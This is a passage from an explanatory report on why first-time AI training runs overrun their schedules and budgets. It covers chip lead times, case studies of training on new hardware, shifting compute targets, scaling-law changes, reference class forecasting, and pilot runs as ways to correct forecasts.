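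| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A laboratory that has only rented chips has no record of waiting for them. If it grows tenfold and has to buy chips, a forecast based on its own experience would assume no lead time, when the real one is about six months. Renters may now have to wait too, since the rise in H100 rental prices in early 2026 suggests that chips had become harder to find.

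Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It also expects investors to increase their spending in steps, checking the returns from one cluster before paying for the next. Longer lead times would then delay each investment decision as well as the construction of each cluster. At the 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves that date to about 2035.

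The direction of this argument is more convincing than its numbers. The same essay later puts the increase at eight months per tenfold step and says that four months is plausible. xAI built its first large data centre in about four months, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, says that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, compared with two to three years in the table.

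### Training on a new generation of chips

Software may not be ready when new chips arrive. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell chips. Even the most advanced operators had trouble with the copper connections between the chips, and the tools for diagnosing faults were poor. The system cost about 1.6 times as much per chip as the H100 to buy and run, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth using.

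Upstage's Solar Open is a well-documented case of training on a new chip. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company had 480 B200s and chose a model that it could train on 20 trillion tokens within three months. At first, the software processed 4,000 tokens a second, which must be the speed per chip, because training would have taken more than a century if that were the speed of the whole cluster. At 4,000 tokens a second per chip, the 19.7 trillion tokens that Upstage prepared would have taken 119 days without interruptions.

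To finish training in three months, Upstage needed to process at least 5,200 tokens a second per chip, 30% more than it did at the start. Its engineers eventually raised the speed to 7,200, which cut the training time without interruptions to 66 days and left more than three weeks for failures and other delays.

New hardware accounted for only part of the problem. The tool that compiles code for the chips didn't support the latest version of Nvidia's software, so engineers patched it by hand. The speed first rose from 4,000 to 6,200, mostly because of changes to the training software and the way the chips shared work. A team using older chips might have needed many of these changes too. A later software update and a fix for numerical instability raised the speed to 7,200. At one stage, the speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 when Upstage went from 16 servers to 60, so a forecast based on the smaller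 test would have been too optimistic.

Arcee's Trinity Large was among the first large models trained on Nvidia's B300 chips. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that early test versions of PyTorch 2.10, the underlying software, didn't fully support the chips and later ones ran more slowly, so the team had to search for a version that worked well. The team had expected frequent hardware failures and kept spare machines ready. GPU faults did recur, but became less common as firmware updates arrived.

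While its model was training, Arcee AI described a dataset of 20 trillion tokens in *The Trinity Manifesto* and promised a release in January 2026. The main run took 33 days on 2,048 chips, according to The Decoder, but covered only 17 trillion tokens. At the same pace, 20 trillion would have taken about 39 days. Sirovatka and colleagues mention limited time and compute but don't say why the team stopped at 17 trillion. Comparing only the dates would miss this 15% cut in the planned training.

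The speed of the run also shows that scaling a forecast by a chip's peak speed can mislead. By the standard rule, Trinity's chips averaged about 227 teraFLOP/s of useful work, including interruptions, compared with about 396 for an older H100 at 40% utilisation. The model's design probably explains much of the difference, because each token uses only four of its 256 experts, which makes it hard to keep the chips busy.

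Experience with one type of chip may not carry over to another. DeepSeek had trained V3 smoothly on Nvidia chips but couldn't complete a successful training run for R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) says this was the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May 2025. The account rests on three unnamed people, but if it is right, one of the most capable AI laboratories was effectively a beginner on the new chips.

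Other teams have changed suppliers successfully. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) documents a full-scale run on chips and network equipment from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta engineers got AMD's MI350X to match Nvidia's B200 on recommendation models, but only after changing AMD's core software and the models themselves. A forecast based on the final speed would leave out that work.

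A short trial on the new chips helps, but it can miss faults. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) warns that passing a quick test is no evidence that a full run is safe if the amount of work per chip depends on the data. Benchmarks can miss faults too. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports a training test on 8,192 GB300-generation chips that finished in about two minutes, which is too short to show how often a run of several weeks would stop.

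Phoebe Liu, a journalist at The Information, reports that executives at several cloud providers expect the next-generation Rubin racks to be much simpler to install than the first Blackwell racks. If they are right, a planner who allowed for delays like those in 2025 would overestimate the delay.

### Fixed and moving targets

When a training run starts late, the compute it needs may have changed. Better methods reduce the compute required to reach a fixed level of ability, such as that of a particular model from last year. But an organisation that aims to match the best models at the time of release needs more compute as the leading developers train larger models.

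Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about threefold a year. Its essay on lead times puts the growth of the leading laboratories' training compute at fivefold a year. After a delay of *t* years, the two requirements are:

fixed target = original compute ÷ 3ᵗ

moving target = original compute × 5ᵗ

With a six-month delay (*t* = 0.5), the fixed target needs about 58% of the original compute, and the moving target about 2.2 times as much.

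The second formula assumes that the newcomer adopts the leaders' new methods. If the newcomer keeps its original methods, it also needs extra compute to make up for the leaders' better ones. The table applies a six-month delay to the hypothetical 45-day run and assumes that the run's original budget was enough for either goal on the day of the forecast.

| Goal | With the latest methods | With the original methods |
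|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of ability | 0.58 times the compute, 26 days | The same compute, 45 days |
| Match the best models | 2.2 times the compute, 101 days | 3.9 times the compute, 174 days |

A newcomer that used the same forecast for both goals would overestimate the compute for one and underestimate it for the other. It could make both errors even if it predicted its utilisation and failure rate perfectly. The overrun ratio for a project that aimed to "match the leading models" therefore depends partly on how fast other companies moved.

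The rate of improvement is uncertain: Epoch AI's estimates range from twofold to sixfold a year. A six-month delay could therefore cut the compute needed for a fixed target to between 41% and 71% of its original level. The growth of frontier compute may also not last. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that laboratories might keep up the fivefold pace for another one or two years by devoting more of their chips to training.

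A newcomer may also be unable to use all the progress, since some of the best methods are trade secrets and others help mainly at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the biggest single improvement, the switch to the Transformer design in 2017 and 2018, helped larger models more. A small project's requirements may therefore not fall by the threefold estimated for frontier models.

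The cost of a given amount of compute changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, so waiting six months should cut the price of each operation by about 14%. But the price of renting an H100 rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, so a newcomer that relied on the long-term trend would have budgeted too little.

### When the scaling laws changed

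Changing methods can overtake experienced laboratories too. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper, the source of the standard compute rule, recommended that developers use most of any increase in compute for a bigger model and relatively little for more data. Several leading laboratories built very large models and trained them on about 300 billion tokens.

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that this advice was wrong. Model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With a similar amount of compute, their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that was four times as large but was trained on only 300 billion.

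Meta had finished training OPT-175B two months earlier, with fewer than two tokens per parameter. Under the new rule, the same compute would have suited a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. BigScience had even worse timing, because it had started BLOOM's final run less than three weeks before the rule appeared.

Both teams had judged the compute for their chosen model correctly, but their plans were out of date because a smaller model could have done better for the same money. To follow the new rule, OPT's developers would also have needed more than three times as much text.

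*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake took so long to correct partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge. Even a laboratory with a long record of smaller runs might therefore have had little reason to doubt the old advice.

### Is it better to start later?

If chips and methods keep improving, a project with a fixed deadline may do better by waiting. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* turns this into a calculation. A developer has a fixed budget and must finish by time *T*. If it buys its chips and starts at time *S*, the compute it gets is proportional to:

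(T − S) × e^(g × S)

The first part is the time left for training, T − S, which shrinks as the developer waits. The second is the quality of the chips and methods, which grows at a continuous rate *g*. Waiting helps as long as quality rises faster, in percentage terms, than the remaining time shrinks. The two rates are equal when T − S = 1/*g*, so the best run lasts 1/*g* years, however distant the deadline.

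The essay counted only hardware progress and put *g* at 0.281 a year, which gives a limit of about three and a half years. Including better methods shortens the limit. Epoch AI currently estimates that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold, so *g* is the sum of their natural logarithms, 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40. The limit is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

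Suppose the deadline is 18 months away. The table counts a threefold improvement in methods as equivalent to three times the compute.

| Start | Time left for training | Chips and methods, relative to today | Result per dollar, relative to starting today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 18 months | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| After 6 months | 12 months | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| After 9.4 months | 8.6 months | 3.0 | 1.43 |
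| After 12 months | 6 months | 4.1 | 1.35 |
| After 15 months | 3 months | 5.7 | 0.96 |

Starting any time between six and 12 months from now is nearly as good as starting on the best date. On these assumptions, a newcomer whose chips arrive six months late could end up with a better model by the deadline, but only if the chips are as good as those on sale when they arrive. If the supplier delivers older chips, the newcomer will benefit only from improved methods.

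The limit also depends on whether a developer can upgrade hardware during the run. *The Longest Training Run* originally put it at less than three months for developers who can't and less than 1.2 years for those who can. Epoch AI now favours the second case, because engineers can add new chips partway through. Engineers can also change methods during a run. Arcee's team gained about 5% in speed from a software upgrade during Trinity's run and introduced a new way of mixing documents for the last phase.

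*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, from a spring 2023 research programme, tested the model against past projects and found that developers don't seem to make this calculation. It started with 746 training runs, of which 95 had enough information for most of the tests. On average, the runs used chips that had been on the market for 2.54 years, and so got about half as much computing power per dollar as the best chip would have given. For runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average was three years. Developers who had delayed to get better hardware would presumably have bought newer chips.

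The theory also predicts that, within a given year, longer runs should use worse hardware, because their developers started earlier. The data showed this pattern only in 2016, which had just four runs. Members of EleutherAI's online community said that they and other researchers rarely planned around future chips, because the jumps between generations are too hard to predict. Buyers can also keep using their chips or rent them out after a run, which the theory does not account for.

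These objections are strong against the theory as a description of how developers behave, but weaker against the limit itself. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which rules out only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months. The data also end in about 2023, before the leading laboratories began competing so hard for the newest chips.

The study set a rough limit of six months for any training run before 2030, but the run for Barcelona's 40-billion-parameter model had already passed eight months by January 2025. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers' runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects them to reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

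The habit of using older chips gives a newcomer a much better reference class for its forecast, an advantage that the theory leaves out. By the time a chip is two or three years old, other teams have published utilisation figures and failure records for it, and engineers have fixed many of the early software faults. However, the newcomer gets less computing power for its money.

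## What makes a first forecast more accurate?

The best-supported way to correct a first forecast is to calculate an adjustment from how similar projects turned out, instead of relying on judgement. This can remove much of the bias, but any single forecast may still be far off. AI developers can also train on the real cluster for a few days before the full run to measure how fast the chips will work. Neither method helps much with problems that appear rarely or late in a run.

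### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a calculation. It has three steps, shown here for the invented 45-day plan:

1. The planner collects similar past projects. Suppose there are five training runs.
2. The planner works out each project's overrun ratio and puts the ratios in order. The invented runs have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.3.
3. The planner multiplies the new plan by one of these ratios, choosing a higher one if an overrun would be very costly.

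| Ratio used | Corrected forecast | Chance that the new run takes no longer |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 1.4 | 63 days | 1 in 2 |
| Fourth of the five, 1.7 | about 77 days | 2 in 3 |
| Highest, 2.3 | about 104 days | 5 in 6 |

These chances assume that the new run resembles the five past runs, so that its ratio is equally likely to have any rank among the six. None of the five past ratios gives a 90% chance of finishing in time. A forecaster would need at least nine past runs for one of their ratios to give that chance.

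Missing cases can also easily distort a set this small, and developers seldom publish their failures. If the set is missing two abandoned runs that would have taken three times as long as planned, the median ratio should be 1.7 and the forecast 77 days instead of 63.

The past forecasts must also be of the same kind as the new one. BLOOM's training took 0.93 times its planned duration, but its planners had allowed for downtime. The 45-day plan has no such allowance, so multiplying it by 0.93 would give 42 days, less than the run needs even if nothing goes wrong.

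Relying on the single most similar project is risky too. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a government organisation whose software project went unusually well because its staff were exceptionally skilled. The organisation used that project's time as the forecast for a similar project, and the second one overran badly. As a rule of thumb, they suggest giving equal weight to the closest case and the typical one. If the closest of the five runs had a ratio of 1.1, averaging it with the median would give 1.25, or a forecast of 56 days.

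### Has it worked in practice?

Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) presents the method's first practical use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The budget was £320 million, including a 25% margin. Reviewers raised this to £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £400 million for an 80% chance. They warned that their correction was probably too small, since it came from projects at a later stage of planning. The trams started running in 2014, three years late, and cost about £628 million in 2004 prices. The comparison with the forecasts is rough because the route changed.

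Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that the average cost overrun was 38% before the change and 5% after it. However, the first figure covers 50 large public projects in general, and the second covers 39 transport projects. Park also measured costs only from when a project was fully designed, so the result is weak evidence about early estimates, which tend to be the least accurate.

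Larger margins alone could explain much of the fall. After the change, the typical British project cost about 5% less than its budget, but projects ranged from 58% under to 176% over. The method seems to have removed most of the bias but left large errors in individual forecasts.

Park compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had simulated the risks on a computer instead. British planners set budgets that they expected half of the projects to meet, and 62% did. American planners expected 70% of projects to meet their budgets, but only 53% did. The British result could easily be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain why so few American projects met their budgets.

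*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable but mixed results. For 420 Turkish building projects, reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts before the design stage, while statistical models did better once planners had detailed estimates. Icelandic road planners had little to gain, because their forecasts were already fairly accurate. A long study of a Danish public project found no improvement, which its author blamed on the politics behind the estimates.

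Supporters of reference class forecasting expect it to help most with projects that an organisation has never attempted, which would make it ideal for a new AI laboratory. But such projects are the hardest to match with past ones. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* that the method forecast both cost and time more accurately than two common alternatives. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, it did so only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

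Planners can rarely find a large set of past projects that closely resemble their own. A class of all large training runs would mix very different models and clusters, while a class of first runs at one size on one type of chip might be empty. Planners of fusion power plants have the same problem, since nobody has yet built a commercial one. One group of researchers suggested using other projects of similar novelty and complexity instead. For a new laboratory, that could mean other teams' first runs on new clusters, even if their models were much smaller.

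Higher forecasts can also stop worthwhile projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects in which the method screened out some good dams as well as bad ones, with no overall economic gain. Project sponsors may also learn to submit lower estimates if they know that someone will raise them.

### Listing every component

Listing everything the work involves helps planners who would otherwise forget some of it. In one experiment described in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's book, people expected formatting a document to take eight and a half minutes, while those first reminded of what the job included, such as italics and special characters, expected it to take 13. The book also reports that estimates were 10% too low on average for software projects that used checklists and 38% too low for those that didn't, though planners who use checklists may also be more careful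 in other ways.

Planners can go further and estimate each component separately. This tends to raise the total, which helps only if the total was too low:

| Experiment with office tasks | Estimating several tasks as a whole | Estimating each task separately |
|---|---|---|
| People tended to overestimate | 2% and 5% too high | 9% and 10% too high |
| People tended to underestimate | 13% and 26% too low | 0% and 8% too low |

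The two percentages in each cell are for different sets of tasks.

A forecast that lists every stage of a project can still be too low if the planner adds up the most likely times. Suppose a project has five stages, each with an 80% chance of taking four days and a 20% chance of taking 14. The most likely times add up to 20 days, but the average total is 30, and the chance that all five stages take four days is only about one in three. Planners should therefore add the average times, which include the occasional long delay.

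Other developers' reports describe many problems that a newcomer wouldn't know to include in its forecast, such as repeated stages of later training, slow data loading and queues for a shared cluster. Asking a team to imagine more problems is less useful. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no evidence that this makes estimates more realistic, and in a few studies people who had to name many risks became more optimistic, perhaps because they struggled to think of the last few.

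When researchers asked software professionals how long a project would take under ideal conditions, and then how long it would really take, the second estimate was 30% higher than usual and more realistic. The 45-day plan assumes ideal conditions, so a team could use it as the answer to the first question.

### Learning from one's own errors

An organisation with its own records can use them as a reference class. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg demonstrated this on 145 software projects, using the errors in past estimates to set a range for new ones.

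Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen offer a version that needs only two facts about a developer's earlier runs. Suppose one in five took no more than 90% of the planned time, and four in five took no more than 150%. If the ratios follow a lognormal distribution, a common pattern with a long tail of large overruns, the middle forecast for the 45-day plan is about 52 days, with a 90% chance that the run will take between 32 and 86 days. A newcomer would have to take these facts from its small runs, which may have gone more smoothly than a large one will.

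People who know how far their past estimates missed don't necessarily use that knowledge in new ones. In *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Moløkken asked 19 teams at one company to estimate the work needed for a web-based system and to give a minimum and maximum they were almost sure of. Nine of the teams first had to recall how far similar projects had missed their estimates. On average, they said about a third had overrun by at least 50%, including 14% that had taken more than twice the estimated work.

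| Average, as a share of the team's best estimate | Teams that recalled past errors | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 88% | 71% |
| Maximum | 146% | 150% |

The teams used their record to rule out finishing early but mostly ignored it when they set the maximum. Based on their own account of the past, seven of the nine should have set the maximum at about 200%, which for the 45-day plan would be 90 days instead of about 66. This is a good reason to calculate the correction instead of asking the team to keep past overruns in mind.

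Training people to reflect on their errors has also had disappointing results. Researchers at Simula paid 20 software professionals to estimate and complete five programming tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, spent about 30 minutes after each task analysing their estimate. This group wrote down sensible lessons, such as allowing more time for testing and unknown events. Yet over the last four tasks, their median error was 50%, compared with 49% for the others.

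Both groups became more accurate during the study. Without the second group, the researchers might have credited the sessions with an improvement that came from practice. But the tasks took only hours and the estimates had almost no average bias, so the study can't show whether such sessions would help a team that regularly underestimates large projects.

Feedback did help people judge their uncertainty, but slowly. In another experiment, software professionals gave a range for each of 30 tasks that they were 90% sure would contain the actual time. They learned the answer after each task. Their ranges were correct 64% of the time in the first ten tasks and 81% in the last ten. A laboratory can't practise on 30 large training runs, but it could ask outsiders to judge the range. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that developers who saw a colleague's past errors judged the uncertainty of that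 colleague's estimates much more realistically than people judged the uncertainty of their own.

Estimators should also not know the date that managers or investors want. In research with software professionals, the only reliable protection against being swayed by a misleading number was not to see it. Participants who had just learned about anchoring, and whom the researchers had warned that the number was misleading, still gave answers nearly three times as high after a high number as after a low one.

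### Measuring speed with a pilot run

AI developers have some methods that road builders and Olympic hosts lack. Each one improves a different part of the forecast:

| Method | What it can correct | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot run on the actual cluster | Utilisation and ordinary recovery time | Rare faults and later stages |
| Small models | Expected quality and some settings | Instability at full size |
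| Published recipes and logbooks | Forgotten stages and unnecessary experiments | Faults in the newcomer's own system |
| Supplier's guarantee | Some of the cost of faulty machines | Time lost by the rest of the cluster |
| Hired veterans | Forgotten stages and slow repairs | Differences from their old system |

In a pilot run, the team trains the planned model on its own cluster for a few days. If utilisation in the pilot for the 45-day plan is 30% instead of 40%, the forecast rises to 60 days before allowing for interruptions. Three days on all 4,096 chips would cost about $590,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, or 7% of the optimistic budget. If nothing needs changing, the team can continue training from the pilot's last checkpoint.

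Failures take longer to measure. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of this size would fail about every 12 hours, so the team would see around six failures in three days. Six failures would be consistent with a true average anywhere from one every 5.5 hours to one every 33 hours. But six restarts are enough to show whether recovery usually takes minutes or hours, and the team can switch off a few servers on purpose to get more practice.

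Rare problems probably won't appear in a short pilot. A fault that occurs once a month on average has about a 10% chance of appearing in a three-day pilot and a 78% chance in 45 days of training. The pilot also doesn't test later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which need their own short trials.

A pilot on part of the cluster is cheaper but can be misleading. In Upstage's work on Solar Open, published in 2026, the planned training would have taken about 86 days on all 60 servers at the speed per chip measured on 16 servers. It would have taken 111 days at the lower speed that all 60 first reached together. A forecast from the small run would have been 22% too low, even without counting interruptions.

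### Predicting a large model from small ones

Developers train small models mainly to forecast how good a large one will be. They train several of increasing size, fit a curve relating compute to error on unseen text, and extend the curve to the planned size. This helps them choose how much compute to buy, which a pilot run can't do.

Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* describes the experiments behind Tülu 3, an Allen Institute for AI project to improve Meta's finished Llama 3.1 models through further training. About 80% of the experiments used the model with 8 billion parameters, 19% used the one with 70 billion, and only a handful used the largest, with 405 billion. An experiment on the smallest model took at most 32 chips for less than a day, or under 770 GPU-hours. Three days on the 256 chips used for the largest would take about 18,400 GPU-hours.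 Results on small models carried over very well to larger ones, although switching to a different base model was harder.

Further training starts from a model that already works, so less can go wrong than in a main run. Foreman's small runs showed no sign that the 80-billion-parameter runs would break down, and even a perfect forecast of the large model's quality would not have revealed it.

An extrapolated curve can also be wrong for years before anyone notices. OPT's and BLOOM's developers chose such large models on advice based on experiments with smaller ones. A team can reduce this risk by fitting the curve without the largest of its small models, then checking whether the curve predicts that model's result. The team has little reason to trust the curve at a thousand times the compute if it is already wrong at ten times.

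### Borrowing experience

Published recipes reduce the number of experiments a newcomer needs. Interconnects estimates that advancing the state of the art takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work, and suggests that two to four engineers could apply Tülu 3's methods. These figures are a practitioner's rough judgement, but they imply that a newcomer should decide whether it is copying or inventing before it sets a budget. Recipes leave out what went wrong and how long the repairs took, but logbooks such as OPT's record both.

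A cloud provider's guarantee protects a renter's money better than the renter's schedule. Suppose a contract promises that each server will be available 99% of the time, and the hypothetical run needs 512 servers at once. If the servers fail independently, all 512 will be working only about 0.6% of the time. With ten spares, at least 512 would be working about 98% of the time. For a large run, a promise of spare machines is therefore more useful than a slightly higher availability percentage.

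Compensation may also cover only a tiny part of the loss. At $2 per GPU-hour, if one server stops for an hour and the provider refunds only that server, the renter gets back $16. If the fault stops the whole run, the renter wastes about $8,200. A newcomer could negotiate compensation for the time its whole job loses, but a full refund still wouldn't recover the lost days.

Experienced hires can warn a new team about stages it has forgotten and recognise a fault that would take beginners days to diagnose, but their time estimates deserve more caution. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which people predicted how long beginners would need to learn some voicemail operations. Experts were more optimistic than the beginners, while people with moderate experience were more realistic, perhaps because they still remembered the difficulties.

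A veteran of a leading laboratory may forget how much the laboratory's recovery software and support staff helped. The new team could ask how long each kind of problem took to fix and which tools the laboratory used, instead of asking only for a total. If the team has several experienced people, it should collect their estimates separately before they discuss them. At one software company, a structured version of this process, with discussion and repeated estimates, cut the median error from 50% to 33%.

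### Counting the same delay twice

These corrections overlap. Suppose the pilot for the 45-day plan shows 30% utilisation, and records from similar clusters suggest that 80% of the time will be effective. The forecast is then 75 days. If the planner also multiplies by the reference class's median of 1.4, it becomes 105 days. But the earlier runs probably overran partly because of low utilisation and interruptions, so the 105-day forecast counts some of the same delays twice.

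The planner could instead compare the two forecasts, 63 days from the reference class and 75 from the measured inputs. The 75-day forecast is the better guide to the final run here because it uses the team's own speed. The planner should then add time only for what neither forecast covers, such as a late start, a second attempt or a fault that takes a week to find.
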